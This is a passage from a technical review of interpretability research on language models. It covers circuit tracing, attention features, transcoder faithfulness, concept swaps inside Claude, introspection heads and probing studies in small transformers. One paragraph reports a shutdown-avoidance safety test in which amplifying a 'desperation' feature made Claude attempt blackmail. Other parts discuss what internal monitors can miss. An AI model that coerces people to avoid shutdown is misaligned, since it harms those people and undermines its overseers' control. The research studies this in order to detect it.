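Ameisen and colleagues also traced the Michael Jordan prompt in the 18-layer model. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from "Jordan" to basketball. Suppressing the features on either path greatly changed the logit for "basketball" but affected those on the other path less. This supports Chughtai and colleagues' account that the subject and the relation contribute separately to the answer.

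### Familiar names and the default refusal

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku outputs an apology stating that it has no record of such a person. Active sport features push the output towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so refusing appears to be the default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features.

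Activating the familiar-name features in the Batkin prompt made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse to answer about Jordan, and most of these effects required interventions far larger than the features' normal activation levels, so the circuit is incomplete.

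Features for familiar names may explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Haiku refuse to answer. Haiku had apparently recognised the name without having the information to answer correctly.

Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing the two prompts. The graph for the Jordan prompt would not normally show it, because the graph leaves out inactive features and the suppressed refusal features are mostly inactive.

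### How well graphs predict interventions

The researchers chose these cases from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For one disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why Claude refused.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more broadly by removing one feature and measuring the effect on another. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. They then made the same changes in the original model and in the one with copied attention and error terms. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew considerably over further layers.

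Groups at several organisations have since reproduced many of the findings in smaller open models. In a joint review of that work, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe the graphs as a source of hypotheses that interventions can test. They also note that a graph traces a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds in general.

### What frozen attention leaves out

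A graph with fixed attention weights shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. When "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, Haiku predicts "Sally", as an induction head would. The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why a head attended to it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. If the residual stream is a sum of features, $\sum_i a_i u_i$ at the query position and $\sum_j b_j v_j$ at the key position, a head's attention score before the softmax is

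$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j\; u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j$$

plus terms for constants and reconstruction error. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The method also records how much each head contributes to each edge. To keep chains of heads from multiplying the possible paths, it uses sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects through MLPs are no longer exactly linear.

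In the Sally example, the relevant heads respond to features at "Sally" that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing these features from the heads' keys made Claude predict generic aunts' names. The researchers had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest. They suspect that the other heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen, as in the Hydra effect.

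The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism for checking statements. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, "concordance" heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and "discordance" heads do so if they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the correct colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

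Explaining a score doesn't fully explain attention, because positions compete in the softmax. Researchers still have to check by hand why a head did not attend elsewhere. The number of heads and feature pairs also makes attention hard to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduced this difficulty by training GPT-2 further to use sparse attention. Accounting for 90% of an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* uses a method from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team to offer graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that include attention features as nodes.

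### Two features for "green"

Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it most and the output words it directly promotes. Goel, Kauvar and Turner show in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that two features can look alike in both respects and still affect the answer differently.

Researchers asked Claude for the colour of grass in one word. Two features in similar middle layers, A and B, were active on the same token, and both appeared to represent green. Inhibiting A changed nothing, while inhibiting B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red".

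Downstream, feature A connects mainly to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in software, while feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". This suggested that feature A should matter if the question asked for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

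To rank the connections, they used a measure that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced:

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the dot product between what feature $i$ writes and what feature $j$ reads. Because millions of features share one stream, this product can be large even for two features that are never active together. The fraction lowers the score of such pairs. But a feature is also rarely active at the same time as one it suppresses, so the measure handles suppression poorly and would tend to miss links like the one from familiar names to the refusal features.

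Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. The score is $(r-1)/(n-1)$, where $r$ is the rank it gave the correct feature and $n$ is the group size, so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

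| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Adding downstream features to the usual descriptions improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355 (lower is better). This gain is modest and was measured on only ten groups, and the ranking was still far from perfect. The researchers had also chosen features that the usual descriptions could not easily distinguish, so those descriptions were bound to do badly. The hex-code test is more convincing because the connections led to a new prediction that was correct.

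One group of three features in the ranking test concerned the colour of a sapphire. Only one of them connected consistently to naming blue. Another was about red, green and blue as a set, and the third seemed to be about colour in general. Inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to "red", but inhibiting the others did not change it.

The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Several features appeared to represent desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on it, and the others connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that one feature made Claude attempt blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. A monitor based on one of the others could raise false alarms when a text merely discussed desperation.

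### Tracing neurons without a trained replacement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether circuit tracing needs a transcoder. They trace the model's own MLP neurons, so there are no reconstruction errors to account for. Earlier comparisons had often used an MLP's output coordinates, which mix many neurons. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller.

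Arora and colleagues score the neurons by running the original model forward and using a linear approximation only when computing gradients. They then test the selected neurons in the original model by setting all other neurons to their average activations. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. The circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

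They also repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same kinds of groups as in Claude. Changing a group's activations altered the top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing "Texas" produced capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron for saying a capital switched most answers from the capital to the state.

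Finding the Texas step in a different model, without a transcoder, makes it less likely that the transcoder created the step. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons knowing which groups to expect. Tracing neurons also doesn't solve the attention problem, since the gradient calculation treats attention weights as fixed.

### Steps that a transcoder can skip

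Letting features write to many layers makes graphs simpler. In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Some of the removed steps repeat one feature across layers, but others could be real intermediate computations.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) argues that training encourages such omissions. Lange and colleagues built a two-layer network that decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. Their cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly with no second-layer features active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Removing the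 only neuron in the original network's second layer destroys the answer, so the original network does need that layer.

Their explanation is that an already active feature can write to more layers with only a small increase in the penalty, which usually depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{9} = 3$, while nine separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 9.

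Real models show a similar tendency. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the support for the top output token came from features in the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma recites the MIT software licence. With separate transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs helped to produce "sell". Suppressing them changed the word to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no such features and suggested that Gemma had simply memorised the text. Lange and colleagues say they cannot be certain which graph is right.

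One reader objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on some. Lange replied, correctly, that two circuits could agree on every input and still work differently, but the test would show whether the lookup table misleads in practice. Another reader had trained transcoders for Qwen 3 with a separate penalty for each layer, the fix that Lange and colleagues consider most promising. This penalty made little difference to how active features were spread across layers, so the form of the penalty may not be the main cause.

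A larger study found a weaker tendency to place features in early layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a transcoder for Qwen3 8B that could distribute 360 active features per token over 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its difficulty seemed to require, and the last layer only 0.9. But layer 16 received the most, so most of the computation had not moved into the first few layers.

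Transcoders for single layers can be unfaithful too. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a network that computes absolute values, using data in which one input was repeated often. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, although the network processes it like any other. Penalising differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the network's removed the feature in this toy case.

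The argument by Lange and colleagues therefore weakens conclusions drawn from a step's absence from the graph more than those drawn from a step that interventions confirm. If the graph for the Dallas prompt had shown no "Texas" features, the transcoder might have skipped them. But the graph did show them, and replacing them with "California" features changed Claude's answer to "Sacramento", so this kind of omission is not a reason to doubt that step.

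## Experiments that swap one concept for another inside Claude

The swap of "Texas" for "California" relied on features from a trained transcoder. The Jacobian lens is an easier source of directions because it gives one for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to swap concepts inside Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and checked which answers changed.

### Exchanging two coordinates

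At each layer, the lens gives every token $t$ a vector $v_t$. On average over many texts, moving the activation a small distance along $v_t$ raises the token's score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction (*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, 2026).

There are more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough of them can reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. The J-space at a given layer consists of all sums

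$$\sum_{t \in S} a_t v_t, \qquad a_t \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

where $S$ is any set of up to $k$ tokens, and $k$ is usually no more than 25. That is roughly how many of the vectors are active at a typical position in the middle layers. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations.

To swap a source concept $s$ for a target $t$, the researchers find the amounts $c_s$ and $c_t$ of the two vectors that best fit the activation, and exchange them:

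$$h' = h + \alpha\,(c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1 for a plain exchange. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 2). The activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". After the swap it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 3 of "ant", which gives (2.8, 2.4, 2). The third coordinate stays the same because it is 0 in both vectors.

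A swap doesn't require a second prompt, unlike the exchanges between runs in earlier experiments. But the size of the change depends on $c_s - c_t$, so a swap barely changes an activation that contains little of either vector.

### Changing an unspoken step

Claude answered 8 when given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the concept "spider" with "ant" at every position inside Claude changed the answer to 6. Neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word "spider". The prompt still described an animal that spins webs after the swap, so Claude must have taken the number of legs from the altered internal state.

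A swap can also change a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude finished the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" before Claude had written any of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word also influenced the word before it.

The researchers used 50 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step and, inside the model, swapped the intermediate concept for a random one of the same kind. The answer matching the new concept then ranked first in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded less often in all three models.

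These successes could have a simpler explanation. If the vector for "France" overlaps with the vector for "Paris", swapping "France" for another country also swaps part of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the intermediate concept and the answer separately at different depths. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain if the intermediate swap worked only by changing the answer directly.

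*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that Nanda's team got a different result when it repeated this test on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The Qwen result doesn't establish that the model used a separate intermediate step on these questions.

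### Splitting a concept in two

Successful swaps show that J-space directions matter, but other directions for the same concept might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, which typically explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. These are the results on 90 questions:

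| Directions in the swap | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| The two lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows a test of mediation. Later layers can respond to a change in the remainder by writing the new concept into the J-space. Holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values blocks that route and removes most of the remainder's effect.

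The contrast was sharper when Claude had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts brought the new one into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders after rescaling them to the same size. This advantage is partly a result of the method, because the lens selects vectors for their effect on output words. The two-step questions are more informative because the lens selects the "spider" vector for promoting the word "spider", which doesn't guarantee that swapping it will change an answer about the number of legs.

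### One language, four tasks

Claude can hold a concept in the J-space and still not use it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with eight prose passages whose language was obvious but never stated. They gave Claude four kinds of task and, in each, swapped the name of the passage's language for another at the positions of the question. For a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French", the results were:

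| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Report: name the language | Spanish | French |
| Inference: name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Inference: give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Inference: give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continuation: carry on with the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
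| Anomaly detection: does the language change partway through? | Yes | Yes |

The Spanish text in the last task contained an inserted French sentence. Across the eight passages, reports and inferences followed the swap in essentially every trial, while continuation and anomaly detection hardly changed. The language's name, "Spanish", appeared in the lens readouts about equally often in all four tasks, so a monitor reading the J-space could not have told from its presence whether the output depended on it.

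The continuation result is the more convincing of the two null results, because Claude could have switched to French and didn't. But the swap covered only the question, so Claude could still take the language from the passage's Spanish words. The experiment therefore shows that continuation doesn't need the language's name in the question, but not which other information it uses. The unchanged "Yes" is weaker evidence, because exchanging the names of two languages still leaves two languages. Claude may also have detected the change while reading the passage, before the swap could have any effect.

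### Line widths that enter the J-space on request

When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it starts new lines at about the right column, so it must keep track of the width in some form. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 11 such passages and three tasks: continue the text, state how many characters a line contains, or give the first letter of that number. For each task, they swapped the concept of every number in the forties for that of the corresponding number in the sixties, this time at every position.

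In one passage, Claude gave the width as 46, and the swap changed its answer to 65. When Claude had to give only the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". When Claude continued the text instead, the swap did not move its line breaks. The same pattern held across the passages.

Unlike the language names, the numbers were not always readable. They were essentially absent from the lens when Claude continued the text, appeared when it had to state the width, and appeared most often when it needed only the first letter. So the task affects whether a piece of information enters the J-space, even if the answer never mentions it.

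The unchanged line breaks in the line-width experiment add little evidence, because a swap exchanges amounts already in the activation, and where the lens found no numbers there was almost nothing to exchange. The stronger evidence is that Claude still placed the breaks correctly, which shows that it can use information the lens doesn't find. The language experiment is the better test of whether Claude uses the information the lens does find.

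The same concept can have different roles at different depths. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment that gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the later middle layers made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it from the earlier middle layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but Claude said "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to name another country. Claude therefore needs the vector in those earlier layers to avoid the word, but not to say it.

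### Removing the J-space's main contents

To find out which other tasks depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues projected out the ten most active lens vectors at each position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten most likely output tokens of the normal run, to avoid deleting the answer. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage. On translation, summarising, analogies and sonnets, it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. On school maths problems, Claude lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

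Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that need the J-space "flexible" and the others "automatic". They argue that the J-space matters when a task has to pass an intermediate result to whichever later process the prompt calls for. This distinction fits the language and line-width experiments well, but it is harder to apply to the wider set of tasks. They describe recalling a single fact as automatic, yet scores fell sharply on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Scores mostly held up on tasks that involve choosing or copying an answer and fell on tasks that involve producing one. Removing directions that promote words could especially impair the production of text, even when the most likely outputs are spared. The researchers say they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

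### Components that amplify and relay the contents

If many later components use the J-space, their weights should respond strongly to its directions. Gurnee and colleagues first measured how much the next layer's MLP amplifies a direction $v$ compared with random directions $r$:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v) \rVert}{\mathrm{median}_r\, \lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(r) \rVert}$$

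The gain for lens vectors was close to 1 in early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. The gain for the directions that individual neurons write to stayed close to 1 throughout. The measure is approximate because it gives the MLP one direction at a time, while in a real run the MLP's response also depends on the rest of the activation.

Attention heads have to carry J-space content between positions. The researchers scored each head's output-value weights on how strongly they amplify lens vectors and on whether each output resembles its own input vector more than the other lens vectors. The top 1% of heads in the middle layers, which they call broadcast heads, scored much higher on both measures than the best heads for other sets of directions. One of those sets was a random rotation of the lens vectors, which preserves the angles between them. This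 suggests that the heads suit these particular directions and not just any set with the same geometry.

When the outputs of these relay heads were set to zero, 67% of the top 25 tokens in the lens readout stayed in the top 25 at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. Claude's top prediction on ordinary text changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

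The relay heads mattered far more when Claude had to report a concept that the researchers had inserted. They added a lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the user's message, told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought, and asked what it detected. The rate at which Claude reported the inserted concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09 when they removed the relay heads, but did not fall when they removed random heads. Claude didn't write "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the vector had a strong effect only where Claude had to name the thought.

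### Reporting that something changed, and where

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the attention heads behind a similar report in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt listed ten labelled tokens. The researchers either added a concept vector at one of them or changed nothing, and the model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials with an inserted vector, compared with 10% for random guessing. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below 10%, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result.

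Zou and colleagues found that 32 middle-layer heads, which they call gate heads, influenced whether the model reported any change, while one or two router heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. To separate these roles, the researchers took an unaltered run and copied in gate-head outputs from a run with the vector at one position and router-head outputs from a run with it at another. The models named the position from the router-head run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate-head run in 3% to 5%.

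The gate heads could also block a report. When the researchers restored these heads' normal outputs in an altered run, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the router heads' outputs still carried the location. Information about the location can therefore reach the final position without the model reporting it.

How well the gate heads read a change seems to matter more than its size. For concepts that the models located accurately, the main change in the heads' keys was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for other concepts, while the queries read that change 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly.

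Relay heads and router heads both carry information about an inserted concept to the place where the model answers, but the evidence differs. Gurnee and colleagues used Claude's weights to select relay heads that copy many concepts faithfully, and removing those heads impaired reports of which concept was present. Zou and colleagues used patching to select router heads that affect which position the model names. Nobody has shown that the same heads do both jobs in one model. Zou and colleagues also tested only one injection layer and strength per model, so the division between gate and router heads may not extend to free-form reports.

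### Why many swaps fail

If many processes can read the same concept, swapping it for another should change the answer to any question about it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China", for example, changed the capital, language and continent that Claude gave. Overall, however, 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101.

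Swaps failed most often when the source concept was only weakly present along its lens vector, partly because the formula makes a smaller change when there is less of the source concept. Countries were the most strongly present and worked best, while number words did poorly. Claude may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions other than the vectors for "two" or "three".

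Choosing the wrong layer can also make a swap fail. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a prompt asking for the opposite of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" at four times the normal strength produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12 the lens showed only formatting tokens, and from layer 21 onward, information about the word had already reached later positions. For "comfortable" and "unfold", no layer worked, because the lens did not rank "comfortable" among its top five tokens until layer 23. By contrast, copying the whole state of a country's name from another prompt changed the capital at layers up to 21. Swaps in early layers may therefore fail because of the lens, not because usable information is missing.

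The lens also has no vector for a concept without a single-token name, so it can't be used to swap such a concept, though Gurnee and colleagues and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) have extended it to longer expressions. Some Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary stand for whole phrases, which gives researchers another way to look for these concepts. Nanda's team found tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readouts for ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes, but projecting them out had little effect, so their causal role is uncertain.

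A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether or not the model has connected the number to the animal.

### One mechanism or many

The replication on Qwen supports some of the wider claims. The successful multilingual tests included both swaps and readouts, and swapping a concept the model had chosen to name had a weak effect in the right direction. Nanda concludes that models keep intermediate results in a shared form that many processes can use, and that the lens finds this form only approximately. Errors in the lens's vectors matter more for swaps than for readouts, because a swap also pushes the activation along the incorrect part of the vector.

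Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, writing in the same collection as Dehaene and Naccache, accept that some representations are unusually available for reports and reasoning, but question whether these form one connected system. Arithmetic and creative writing, for instance, might each have their own accessible representations, with separate mechanisms and little influence on each other. The lens could still find both sets, because it identifies directions that affect future words, and these may have wide effects for different reasons.

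If concepts competed for space, that would be evidence of a single system. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any one time. After a list of animals, a single colour word replaced most of the animals with colours. Butlin and colleagues consider this suggestive, but the lens may miss other concepts that are active at the same time.

Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what puts a concept into the J-space, so it is unknown whether one mechanism controls entry. The relay heads are the best candidate for a shared mechanism on the output side. Butlin and colleagues find that evidence inconclusive too, because the heads' scores are averages over many lens vectors. Each head might carry only some of the concepts, or carry them imprecisely. Butlin and colleagues would find heads that accurately relay most of the J-space more convincing.

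## Small models in which the task is fully known

When a swap inside Claude has no effect, it is hard to tell what Claude relied on instead, because nobody can list every variable that matters for continuing a Spanish passage. For an artificial task, such as closing brackets in the right order, the full list is short. Researchers can train a small transformer on that task alone, calculate the true value of each variable for every input, and check separately whether a probe can decode the variable and whether the model uses it.

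The drawback is that a model trained on one task may solve it differently from a large model that learned it along with everything else. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trained tiny transformers to pick the unrepeated name from short strings of symbols. A single layer with two attention heads solved the task perfectly. One head mainly raised the logits of both names, while the other raised the correct name and lowered the repeated one. GPT-2 Small's circuit for this task has 26 heads in several layers. The tiny model had only six names to handle, and its training data contained all 60 possible strings.

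Some findings carry over between models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found that heads attending to the previous token develop similarly across Pythia models of four sizes, though their location in the network is less consistent. But other features need a bigger model. The five-layer testbed in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), trained on children's stories, is too small to represent world knowledge or abstract reasoning, for example.

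A small model can provide a clear example of a variable that a probe decodes but the model doesn't use, though it can't show how often this happens in large models.

### Brackets

In a balanced string such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on such strings, using 20 to 40 bracket types. They tracked three variables. Depth is the number of brackets still open. Distance is the number of links between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The top of the stack is the most recent open bracket, which alone determines the type of the next closing bracket.

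| Variable | How well it can be decoded | Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Probe explains 71% to 89% of the variance | Remove the probe's direction | None |
| Distance | Correlation of 0.35 with the true value | Remove two of the probe's directions | None |
| Top of the stack | Probe is right over 99.9% of the time | Block attention to that bracket | −96.7 points |

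The distance figures come from the basic version of the task, and the others come from harder versions. Accuracy is measured on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners. Blocking attention to a random bracket lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 points, so the model depended on the distance directions even less than on random ones.

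The contrast is less clear than the table suggests, because the interventions differ. When Sharma and colleagues removed the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream, accuracy also fell much less than when they blocked attention. The probes read the state after the final layer, and if the researchers removed the direction there too, the removal came too late to affect the second-layer head. When they removed the probe's directions from that head's queries and keys, its attention to the correct bracket, normally close to 1, fell by 0.78 to 0.89. This suggests that the head uses some of the same information to find the bracket, although the study reports no comparison with random directions for this test.

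Depth could also matter for an output that this accuracy doesn't measure. At the maximum depth, the next symbol has to be a closing bracket, so depth helps predict whether a closing bracket comes next, but not its type.

Training the same design again can produce a different solution. One extra run was about as accurate but relied on attention in the first layer instead of the second. The researchers also trained the design to match verbs to their subjects. Blocking second-layer attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs. In the fourth, accuracy fell to chance only when they blocked this attention in both layers.

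### A calculation in stages

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit's position $D$ counts from zero on the right. A formula gives the answer:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

In base 8, for example, the number 83 is written as 123, because 83 = 1 × 64 + 2 × 8 + 3. To find the middle digit, we divide 83 by 8 to get 10.375, round down to 10, and take the remainder after dividing 10 by 8, which is 2.

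Three trained models gave the right answer 99.83% of the time on combinations of $N$ and $B$ that were not in the training data. Linear probes at the token for $D$ also recovered the steps of the formula, explaining essentially all the variance in $B^D$ and 96% of the variance in $N/B^D$. A linear prediction from the three raw inputs explained only 25% and 50%, respectively.

The positions that produce the answer attend to the token for $D$, so they could be reading the quotient $N/B^D$ there. To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from this token, in every layer, with those from another prompt. If the token passed on the quotient, using a prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ should change the answer, but the models kept their original answer every time. When the other prompt had a different $D$, they gave that prompt's answer 99.84% of the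 time. The token therefore passes on which digit to find, not the quotient, even though a probe can read the quotient there.

Darade and Thorat searched for a smaller circuit and found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ travel to the answer positions along mostly separate routes. Keeping about a fifth of the attention connections preserved 93.4% accuracy. They did not work out how the answer positions combine the three inputs, so the model may still do something like the staged calculation there.

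Probes could already decode the intermediate values from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the probe's score on the random network and a perfect score.

### Counting objects in an image

Patching can also reveal an effect where a probe finds little. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them like tokens. All positions can attend to one another, and the model reads its answer from one extra token, called CLS.

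One image contained objects A and B, and a second contained only A. Copying A's middle-layer state from the first image into the second changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though A was in both images. A's state must therefore contain information about the rest of the image, yet linear probes recovered the count only weakly from object patches at that depth. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate on these patches, but copying the patches' states did not change the answer.

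In another mismatch, probes recovered the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token's state changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to the CLS token in the middle layers, which would override a copied state. By the end, the token has stopped collecting the count from the patches. After the last layer, the patches cannot affect the answer, because the model reads it only from the CLS token.

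The middle-layer patches may be hard to decode because each holds only part of the count. When the researchers copied one object's state from an image of three objects into an image of that object alone, the model's answer rose to 2, not 3. A probe trained to read the exact total from a single patch would do poorly on such partial information. The study covers one trained model and 20 pairs of images.

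### Steps that are both decodable and used

Probes and interventions sometimes agree. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studied looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. Each prompt listed the links of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order, and the model had to follow them for a given number of steps. In a model that ran four layers eight times, probes decoded the nodes along the path in order, about one per pass. In an ordinary 32-layer model that had learned the task, probes could decode them only in the last few layers.

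The researchers then replaced the looped model's state with its state from a prompt that had the same ring but a different starting node. In two of three training runs, doing this after the second pass or later always produced the other prompt's answer. In the third run, it always did so only from the sixth pass on.

The copied state determines the answer, but it may contain more than the current node. A stricter test used a state from a prompt with a different ring. A model that relied only on the current node would continue from that node along the ring in its own prompt, and the model did so in only one of five training runs. There is therefore good evidence that the model uses the state as a whole, but weaker evidence that it uses the node decoded by the probe.

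### Why training produces features that the next word doesn't need

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so it may seem odd that they compute anything else. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by splitting the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, into three parts. Let $L_j$ be the error in predicting the token after position $j$. Let $L_j^{sg}$ be the same error with gradients blocked from passing through the vector at position $i$ and one chosen layer. Then

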